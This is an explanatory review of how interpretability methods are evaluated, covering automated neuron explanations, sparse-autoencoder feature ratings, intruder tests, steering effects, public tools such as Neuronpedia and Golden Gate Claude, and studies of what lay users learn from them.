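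The CLIP-based score could be too low if people described DINOv2's features correctly but in words that CLIP failed to match to the photographs. However, the agreement score, which doesn't depend on CLIP, was also low for DINOv2, though only slightly below the scores for CLIP and SigLIP. Two people can describe the same feature correctly in different words, but when descriptions differ more than they do for other networks, more of them are probably wrong.

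In the 2023 experiments, confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy with synthetic images, though not with photographs. The new comparison uses averages for whole networks, and one group of people rated their confidence while another did the location task, so it can't show whether a person's confidence in a particular description was a useful sign that it was right.

### Three kinds of image at once

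Every participant in the main study saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the results which of them helped. The heatmaps probably helped a lot in the location task, because they marked the active area in nine photographs and people only had to find a similar area in a tenth. Participants could have ignored the synthetic image, which they had been told might look "a little bizarre or unnatural".

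The low scores for DINOv2 and SigLIP and the high score for ViT-B are therefore not evidence for or against feature visualization. The closest evidence is still the 2021 covering task, in which replacing some of the photographs with synthetic images made no difference. That experiment used single units of GoogLeNet and the older visualization method, so it doesn't show whether a MACO image adds anything to photographs when people study an SAE feature.

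## Written explanations of language-model features

Language models also have polysemantic neurons, and researchers explain them with short written labels instead of pictures. For example, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, as responding to citations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has an activation at every token.

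Another language model usually writes a neuron's label after reading the passages that activate the neuron most. A language model usually also makes the predictions used to score the label, so a label can get a high score before any person has read it.

### Explain, simulate, correlate

The standard procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For each neuron, the procedure has three steps:

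1. A program runs passages of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and records the neuron's activation at every token. GPT-4 reads the five passages with the highest activations and writes an explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It gets the explanation and some passages, but not the activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
3. The program calculates the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

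score = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(sₜ − s̄)²).

The sums run over all tokens t, and ā and s̄ are averages. Here is an invented example:

| Token | See | you | on | Monday | or | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The simulated values are slightly wrong, but they rise and fall with the real ones, so the score is 0.97. Halving every simulated value would give the same score, because only the pattern counts.

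This is forward simulation with a model in place of the person. Correlation can't show whether the errors would matter to GPT-2 XL, so Bills and colleagues also tried a second score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in their notes for a class. A program replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

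ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the neuron fixed at its average).

A score of 1 means the replacement makes no difference, and 0 means the explanation does no better than using the neuron's average. This test was expensive, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most explanations scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, and scores were lower in deeper layers. OpenAI's summary, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports over 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but describes most of these neurons as not very interesting.

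The low scores may be due to the neurons as much as the explanations, because a short label can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The team therefore also searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain. These scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. But the search adjusted each direction to raise this score, so a large improvement is unsurprising.

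### The contractors of 2023

This study used contractors both to write explanations to compare with GPT-4's and to evaluate explanations. The human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, but still low. GPT-4 was also below human level as a simulator. These comparisons are out of date, since current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023.

When one model writes an explanation and another uses it to predict activations, the wording might carry information that helps the second model but means nothing to a human reader. The team checked for this and found that people preferred the higher-scoring explanations, which makes such hidden codes unlikely. This preference doesn't show that people could have predicted the activations themselves, because someone can prefer an explanation without being able to use it.

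### What a high score can miss

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring of these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

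To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron. They then calculated two shares:

precision = the share of text fitting the explanation that activates the neuron

recall = the share of text activating the neuron that fits the explanation.

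On average, neurons activated on 64% of the text that fit their explanations (precision), and 50% of the text that activated them fit the explanations (recall). One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on a mention of Wednesday but not on a mention of Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The audit was stricter than the original score. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, however weak, whereas the original score was a correlation, which strong activations influence most. Some of the failures may therefore involve activations too weak to matter much.

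But the original score also has a blind spot, which Huang and colleagues demonstrate with a simple case. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses five of the neuron's top passages and five random ones. The top passages contain "2000", so the mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of finding it among five is

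1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%.

The wrong explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open interpretability tools, similarly criticizes overly broad explanations. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation. The group has used simpler tests, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies at scale. In detection, a model reads the label and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature.

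### People rating features

Sparse autoencoders offered a way around polysemantic neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained one with 4,096 features on a very small language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. They wanted to know whether the features were easier to understand than the neurons, and wrote that they trusted no measure more than human judgment.

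One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, did all the rating, and he rated features and neurons blind. The team had noticed that a polysemantic neuron's top examples often look consistent and that its other uses appear only at lower activations. So they divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and had Jermyn rate examples from each interval separately. He rated how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it matched both the text that activated the feature and the tokens that the feature made more likely.

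Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8. A second rater would probably have found such a large difference too, but with only one rater, the study can't show how much the scores depended on him. The team also left out 460 features that were never or almost never active, about 11% of the total.

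Two studies at Google DeepMind used more raters to compare types of sparse autoencoder. The first, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), asked raters whether each feature had an explanation, particularly for its strongest examples. They answered yes (scored as 2), maybe (1) or no (0) without knowing which autoencoder the feature came from. The new gated type scored 0.13 higher than the old one, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, so the team claimed only that the gated type was at least comparable.

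The second study, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), showed raters examples from the whole activation range and asked whether a feature responded mostly to one thing. Three types of autoencoder received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per type, the margin of error for a difference between two types is up to about 12 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

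The table compares these studies with the intruder test of 2025.

| Study | Human judges | Material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one of the researchers | 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons | rate how interpretable they are | median of 12 for features, 0 for neurons |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 for one model, 7 for another | 342 features | yes, maybe or no | new type 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2 |
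| *Jumping Ahead* | 5 | 405 features | yes, maybe or no | three types similar |
| Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | the two researchers | 56 features | find the passage that doesn't belong | 65% correct, with 20% expected from guessing |

In the first three studies, people said whether they understood a feature, but did not have to predict its activation in new text. The experiments with images suggest that such opinions can be a poor guide to how accurately people predict.

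A related problem affects ratings of labels. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and have them judge whether the label fits. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies image networks, says this measures only recall. If a neuron responds to dogs, the label "animals" fits all its top photographs and gets a perfect score, even though the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses. The paper proposes that crowdsourced tests instead measure how well the label correlates with the neuron's activations.

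### The intruder test

Paulo and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, used no labels. They consider a feature interpretable if people can tell text that activates it from text that doesn't, even if those people can't describe the difference.

A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick the intruder, which activates other features but not the one being tested. The other four passages activate it to a similar degree, because the program takes them from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. Highlighting marks the active tokens in those four passages and random tokens in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

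The researchers did the task themselves with 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and judged about 10 to 20 sets of passages for each feature. They were right 65% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so their chance-corrected accuracy was (0.65 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 56%. With the most strongly activating passages, they were right 78% of the time. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

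They also gave the task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024. Its scores for the features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though people mostly did better. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. These three correlations are rough because each judge saw only three to five sets per feature.

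Of the four studies in the table, this is the only one in which a judge could give a wrong answer. But the judges had designed the test and knew what such features tend to look like, so a lay participant might do worse. A judge could also sometimes spot the intruder from the highlighting without understanding the feature, because many features are active on several neighbouring tokens, while random highlights are usually scattered. Using random highlights in all five passages would show how much this matters.

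A variation with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B tested whether weak and strong activations mean the same thing. All five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different strength. If features were only on or off, the model should have found the intruder about 20% of the time, by chance. It succeeded 51% of the time when the other four passages came from the top of the activation range and the intruder came from the bottom. Text that activates a feature weakly is evidently often different from text that activates it strongly, so a label based on the top passages may not describe the weaker ones. This is consistent with the 2023 experiments, in which accuracy dropped when the photographs were less extreme.

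### Labels for untrained networks

A feature that responds to a single word is easy to label and makes every intruder obvious, but it may reveal little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects automated scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The study had no human participants; Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and then did the fuzzing task.

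Trained and random networks often had similar scores. The gap was clearer for the smallest models and narrowed for larger ones. As a control, the team fed each token to the network as fresh random noise, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. Scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the test can detect when there is no pattern to explain.

A random network can't have learned any concepts, but it still treats each occurrence of a word similarly. So when Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model in 2023 and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model, many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Most of the other features made no sense to them.

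Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is 0 if the feature responds to one token only, and log 8 if it responds equally to eight. It rose through the layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature is abstract, however, because the features from the noise control had high entropy too.

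The high scores for random networks are correct, because labels such as "the word file" predict their features' activations very well. Similarly, the Machine Interpretability Score was above chance for an untrained image network with simple colour detectors. Someone who only wants to know when a feature will be active can use the score. It is much weaker evidence that the features represent something the model learned, unless researchers compare it with the score for a random network.

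*Jumping Ahead* includes a milder version of this control, with a trained language model but a random autoencoder. The random autoencoder's features had clearly lower simulation scores than those of trained autoencoders, but their average score was still above zero. The simulator predicted activations for the same passages that the explanations were based on, so even the trained autoencoders' scores don't measure how well the explanations work on new text.

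An average score can also mislead because it gives every feature the same weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of autoencoders with thousands of features each. The ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation. The features that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an average over all features makes an autoencoder look easier to understand than it is in use.

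### Labels and steering effects

All these scores concern the text that activates a feature, but someone who steers a model wants to know how the feature affects the model's output. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" fits both cases, but strengthening the neuron would have a different effect in each. A public demonstration that lets people turn up a feature by name therefore relies on the name also describing the feature's effect.

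The usual method of steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activations at each token:

h′ = h + cŵ.

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, ŵ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength. A positive c strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it.

Bricken and colleagues found that a feature's label often matches its effect on the model's output. When they fixed a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched their interpretation. They also gave Claude the labels and asked it which tokens each feature made more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. But their model had only one layer, so its features act almost directly on the output. In a model with more layers, later layers can change a feature's effect.

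Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL had the effects that their written explanations implied. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with the value it had for a different prompt. If the neuron carried the year, the model's answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found little or no evidence of the implied effects.

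*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The passages that activated the feature most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. From the label, one would expect strengthening the feature to produce more disclaimers. At a steering strength of c = 500, the model instead answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at c = 1,000 the disclaimers disappeared completely.

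Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so the steering had partly damaged the model. When the researchers suppressed a similar feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the model replaced its disclaimers with coherent text in a collective "we" voice. They also screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, largely because strong steering degraded the text first. The study shows that a feature's label can fail to describe the effect of steering it, but not how often this happens.

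Features can also have combined effects that none of their labels suggests. Three features in Qwen had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact, but suppressing all three turned it into sentences full of placeholder words. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount.

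In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a general relationship between interpretability and steering. They trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and gave each autoencoder a score for both. For the interpretability score, a language model wrote labels for the features and used them to predict which passages would activate each feature. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

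They measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of autoencoders:

τ = share of pairs that both scores rank the same way − share that they rank in opposite ways.

The correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. The relationship was strongest among autoencoders with the fewest active features. It disappeared when the team kept only the features best suited to steering, which they found by measuring how much each feature changed the model's confidence about the next token.

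These figures compare whole autoencoders, so they can't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same autoencoder. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work on that question by Arad and colleagues, who scored features separately for how well they describe inputs and how well they affect outputs, and found that few scored highly on both.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured properties of 300 features in each of four models, such as how close a feature's direction is to others and which tokens it directly promotes. Using these properties without labels, a statistical model could partly forecast how consistent the effect of steering a feature would be and how many other features it would disturb. The most useful properties differed between models, and the forecasts were weakest for Gemma-2-2B.

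None of the experiments on interventions in language models described above had human participants. Programs and language models made the predictions and judged the results. Participants in the other studies, including OpenAI's contractors and the judges of the intruder test, worked mainly on the text that activates a neuron or feature. Jermyn came closest to judging effects, because he also considered the tokens that a feature promotes in his ratings.

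No participant in these studies had to use a label to predict what a language model would write or how steering would change its output. Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the outputs of text models, but they tested explanations of the models' decisions, not of features inside the models. For image networks, the 2021 covering task at least tested whether people could predict the effect of changing an input.

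## What lay users learn from public interpretability tools

Since 2019, researchers and AI companies have put feature visualizations, labelled features and steerable models on public websites. These websites give visitors no practice trials or final score, and no published study appears to have measured whether visitors learn to predict what a network will do. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from two studies in which lay people used a chart of a chatbot's internal activations.

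### What visitors can see and do

In April 2020, OpenAI released *Microscope*, the public tool most like the early experiments. It covers every significant layer and neuron of eight well-known image networks, including Inception V1, the network used in the 2020 and 2021 experiments. It shows feature visualizations, plots of how units respond to families of synthetic images, and real images that strongly activate a neuron, according to the technology news site InfoQ (2020). An independent site for Inception V1, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, pairs each synthetic image with the ten ImageNet photographs that activated the neuron most, and shows the part of each photograph most responsible for the activation.

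*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an interactive article in Distill, presents Inception V1 as a map instead of a list of units. Each cell shows a synthetic image representing an average of many activations, labeled with the class that average most supports. Larger cells represent more activations. Visitors can find areas for food, buildings, animal ears or watery backgrounds.

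The main public tool for language models is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created. Visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions, or jump to a random one. A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Visitors can enter their own text to see where the feature responds, or strengthen and suppress features while chatting with a model. In another demonstration on the site, they can watch a model's activations along a direction that Anthropic links to helpful, professional behaviour.

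Browsing sometimes leads to features with no obvious theme. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) tried OpenAI's explorer for GPT-4 features, which can show features at random, and found one that seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. A visitor might guess that the common theme is dealing with an authority, but would need new text to test the guess.

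In 2024, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic took the demonstration down after 24 hours.

The newest kind of tool, the circuit explorer, shows how features affect one another. For a single prompt, it draws an attribution graph, in which the nodes are features and weighted arrows show how strongly one contributes to the next. An example on Neuronpedia shows how a small Google model connects Dallas to Austin, the capital of the state Dallas is in. *WASD* (2026) explains that the graph comes from a replacement model that only approximates the real one, so it may not match what the real model does.

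The graphs are also hard to read until someone groups related features, which usually takes a lot of manual work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features using their written descriptions. It found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. But the quality of the descriptions limits the quality of the groups. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) consider tools such as Circuit Tracer, the software behind many of these graphs, unsuitable for non-experts because such tools often require a background in machine learning.

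| Tool | Status | Closest tested display | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Microscope | OpenAI's announcement still links to it | synthetic images and photographs together, in the 2021 covering task | response plots and free browsing |
| Activation Atlas | article online in August 2026 | synthetic images of single units, in the 2020 experiment | images of averaged activations, and the map as a whole |
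| Neuronpedia's feature pages | online in October 2026 | highlighted passages, in the 2025 intruder test | lay visitors, labels and visitors' own text |
| Golden Gate Claude | closed after 24 hours | none | whether users can predict the effect of steering |
| Circuit explorers | online on Neuronpedia in October 2026 | none | whether a graph helps anyone predict an answer or the effect of an intervention |

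### From the experiments to the websites

Someone could argue from the experiments that visitors learn little about how a network will behave. The argument has three premises:

1. The public displays are like the ones that experimenters tested.
2. Predicting a unit's activation is part of understanding the unit.
3. Visitors do no better than the participants, who had practice and clear-cut examples.

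Microscope's displays are the most similar to those used in the experiments, with the same kinds of image for the same network. In the 2021 covering task, people who saw both kinds of image did only slightly better than people who saw neither. Neuronpedia's displays are much less similar, because visitors read passages and labels instead of looking at pictures. Most of the people who judged such material in experiments were researchers, and nobody has tested lay people with anything like an attribution graph.

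Labels also vary in quality, so results for one set may not apply to another. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia's existing labelling programs produced labels such as "snippets of code" for a model trained only on Python code. That label fits almost everything the model reads, so it is little help for prediction. A new program produced more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". Lin, Chanin and Hanna also warn researchers that the work on this model is not yet fully validated.

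Whether prediction matters depends on what the visitor wants to know. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who suggests that one unit in Inception V1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector. A visitor who believes this should expect, for example, that the unit will respond more to a photograph of a car than to one of a dog, and that covering the wheels will lower its activation. A person who can't make such predictions hasn't understood the claim, so the second premise holds for beliefs about particular units. It has little bearing on visitors who only want a general idea of what researchers study.

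It is plausible that visitors who only look do no better than study participants, who had instructions and practice and were asked mostly about extreme images. Participants' accuracy fell sharply on more ordinary images. Technical training may not help visitors much either, since experts and lay participants got similar scores in a 2020 study, though it was too small to rule out a modest difference. However, visitors choose what to look at and can study it for as long as they like. They can also run small experiments, which no participant in the image studies could do.

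The image experiments give fairly strong reason to think that someone who scrolls through Microscope gains little ability to predict how units respond to ordinary photographs. They are too different from typing sentences into Neuronpedia to support a confident conclusion about people who use that tool.

### The case for the tools

Users can learn about a feature more directly by typing in new text than by reading its top passages. A user testing their own sentences might discover in a minute that Huang and colleagues' "days of the week" neuron did not respond to a mention of Thursday. But they would have to think to test more than one day, and testing only days of the week would never reveal the neuron's response to a sentence about Philadelphia. This testing helps most when users look for cases that could prove the label wrong.

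There is some evidence that interactive tools teach people more than passive materials. Transformer Explainer, a website used by more than 490,000 people, runs GPT-2 in the visitor's browser. Visitors enter text, change settings and watch how the model calculates its next token. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI to study this tool, a blog post or a set of videos. On a seven-question quiz afterwards, the tool group answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group.

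The tool also included a step-by-step written guide, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of experimenting. No group took the quiz without studying first, so it's unclear how many answers people could have guessed or already knew. The questions covered general facts, such as why a transformer has several attention heads (parts that work in parallel to relate tokens to one another). Someone could answer them all correctly and still be unable to predict what a given feature responds to.

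A demonstration can also succeed without teaching users to predict what a model will do. Anthropic said its goal for Golden Gate Claude was to "let people see the impact our interpretability work can have". The change was easy to notice because the bridge came up in answers to most questions. Users could reasonably conclude that a model contains internal features and that changing one can alter what it writes.

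Users had to take even this lesson partly on trust, because they saw only the replies, and a model told to talk about the bridge might have written similar ones. Anthropic explained that it had altered the model's activations instead of giving it an instruction, but users couldn't check this in the chat. Anthropic had also chosen a feature whose label matched the effect of strengthening it, but users would be wrong to assume that every feature's label does.

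Researchers use the tools differently, as a source of ideas to test. OpenAI says fast browsing helped its researchers discover unexpected features, such as detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine detail. At Anthropic, examples like the Golden Gate Bridge suggested that steering might have practical uses, and Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a follow-up study on social biases. The independent site for Inception V1 describes its synthetic images as "a visual hypothesis". A misleading image does little harm if the researcher then runs an experiment that reveals the error.

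This defence is strong, because most of these tools are for researchers. Neuronpedia started with a game, but dropped it in early 2024 to focus on supporting research. If lay visitors don't learn to predict anything, that isn't evidence that the tools fail at their main purpose. But the public often sees the pictures without the follow-up experiments. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) mentioned Microscope's purpose and then told readers that "the real sell here is how dazzling the images are".

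### Felt and real understanding

A visitor who learns little may still come away feeling well informed. Psychologists have studied this as the "illusion of explanatory depth", a term from Rozenblit and Keil (2002). People in their studies thought they knew how things such as zippers and bicycles worked. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that their confidence fell sharply when they had to write detailed explanations.

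The same paper describes how Chromik and colleagues tested this idea with AI. After seeing explanations of a model's decisions, people felt that they understood the model, but they did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Browsing a feature page can similarly make visitors feel informed without requiring them to make a prediction.

*EUCA* (2021) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of 1,150 lay people on an online platform where an AI guesses what they are drawing. People who were shown similar examples as an explanation felt they understood the AI better and thought it more capable. Contrasting examples did not always improve people's impressions, because they exposed the AI's limitations. A page of consistent dataset exemplars is like the similar examples in this study, so it may lead visitors to overestimate both the unit and how well they understand it. Pictures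 that unexpectedly fail to activate the unit might be less satisfying but more informative.

The format matters too. Even a scientifically accurate video can lead people to overestimate what they have learned, and *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) proposes learning tasks as a remedy. In the study by Cho and colleagues, people who watched videos rated their understanding about as highly as those who used the interactive tool, but scored as low on the quiz as the blog readers. One video viewer rated their understanding 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details.

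These findings fit the results for image networks, where people were about as confident about features they located poorly as about those they located well. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

To separate what an explanation adds from what people could have worked out anyway, researchers compare two scores:

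gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested explanations of whole decisions by comparing how well people predicted a model's output with and without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this comparison to a language model's explanations of its own answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

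| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% | 6 |
| Quantity changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | 1 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| All seven types of change | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 |

A score with explanations means little without the score people get unaided. The 84% accuracy in the table, for example, is only 2 points above the 82% that people reached without any help. Across all the questions, the explanations raised accuracy by 2 points, or about 5% of the 38.6 points that people had been missing.

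Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, a much clearer increase than the one in accuracy. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their human data barely support this. With 700 answers in each phase, the margin of error for the overall gain in accuracy is about five percentage points, even if all the answers were independent. Practice could also have contributed to the gain, since the explanations came in the second phase.

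Participants' comments suggest how an explanation can mislead. Some had predicted correctly with a simple rule, such as assuming the model would repeat its answer, but then changed their minds because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no effect on the model's next output. The same could happen to a visitor who reads a vivid passage on a feature page.

### Two studies with lay users

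The research closest to a test of public tools comes from the MIT Media Lab. In the first study, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people designed an emotional-support chatbot by writing instructions for it. About half saw a chart of how strongly the instructions activated directions for traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with the user).

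Participants who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05, but they felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour than those without it. The study did not test whether the chart improved their predictions, because participants made their only numerical predictions before it appeared. The group with the chart trusted the chatbot more after the chat (5.60 compared with 5.13 out of 7). The team attributes this to the chart, but that is uncertain because the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups.

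Karny and colleagues report that people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. For example, they expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the internal scores showed. Yet their predictions correlated with the internal scores for every trait, so they had a reasonable idea of which instructions would produce more empathy or formality. They misjudged the level of a trait, and the measured level depends partly on how the team converted activations into a scale from 0 to 1.

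The second study did measure accuracy with and without a display. In it, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, randomly assigned 246 people to see no chart, a fixed chart or one that changed after every message. Neuronpedia lists what appears to be this interface among its releases, as the "Drift Calibrator". Participants chatted with a bot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits from −10 to +10. The team rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and compared them with the bot's average internal scores:

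error = √[(1/6) Σ (rating − score)²],

where the sum runs over the six traits. In a first session without charts, the typical error was between 0.6 and 0.7, or about a third of the whole scale.

In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than people without one, by 0.36 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person with a chart would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The changing chart worked better than the fixed one, by 0.32 standard deviations.

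The gain is real on the study's own measure, but the chart displayed the same kind of score that the team used to grade the answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy a number, because they had to judge the whole conversation. Participants could still have kept a rough average of the scores on the chart, which would lower their error even if they had learned nothing about how the chatbot behaves.

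One participant asked for advice on making friends, largely ignored the chart, and described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic". The internal empathy score was negative throughout the conversation, so the highest possible rating for empathy counted as a large error. The team thinks the internal score can reveal a tendency that isn't apparent from friendly text. But if other readers also found the replies kind, the participant was right about the behaviour, and the score was a poor standard for judging the rating.

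The team had checked the scores against instructions written to produce each trait at a given strength. The scores explained at least 90% of the variation for every trait. This shows that the scores track the instructed strength, but not that they match how replies come across in a free conversation. Independent readers could settle this by rating the transcripts without seeing the scores.

The second study also asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they could predict the chatbot. Ratings rose by 0.41 points from start to end among people without a chart, but did not rise significantly among people with one. The team takes this as a sign that the charts reduce overconfidence. The evidence is weak, because the rise was only just significant (p = 0.046) and the paper gives no direct test of the difference between the groups.

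### Testing visitors to a public tool

A study of Neuronpedia could use the same subtraction with a better standard of accuracy. One group would spend ten minutes exploring a feature's page, where they could also test their own text, and another group wouldn't see the page. Both groups would then predict which of two new sentences activates the feature more, and what the model will write when the feature is strengthened. Researchers could check the first prediction by running the model, and the second by having readers who don't know the feature's label judge the steered text.

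The group that doesn't see the feature's page should probably still see its label. Anyone who reads "Golden Gate Bridge" can guess that strengthening the feature will produce text about the bridge. If this group had no label, some of the page's apparent benefit would come from the label alone. A third group with neither the page nor the label would show how much the label contributes.

Such a study need not be very large. Suppose each person answers 20 questions and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five points, each group needs about

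2 × (2.8 × 12/5)² ≈ 90 people,

where 2.8 is the number of standard errors that such a test requires. The study would also need many features, since people's scores in the image experiments varied more from unit to unit than from network to network.
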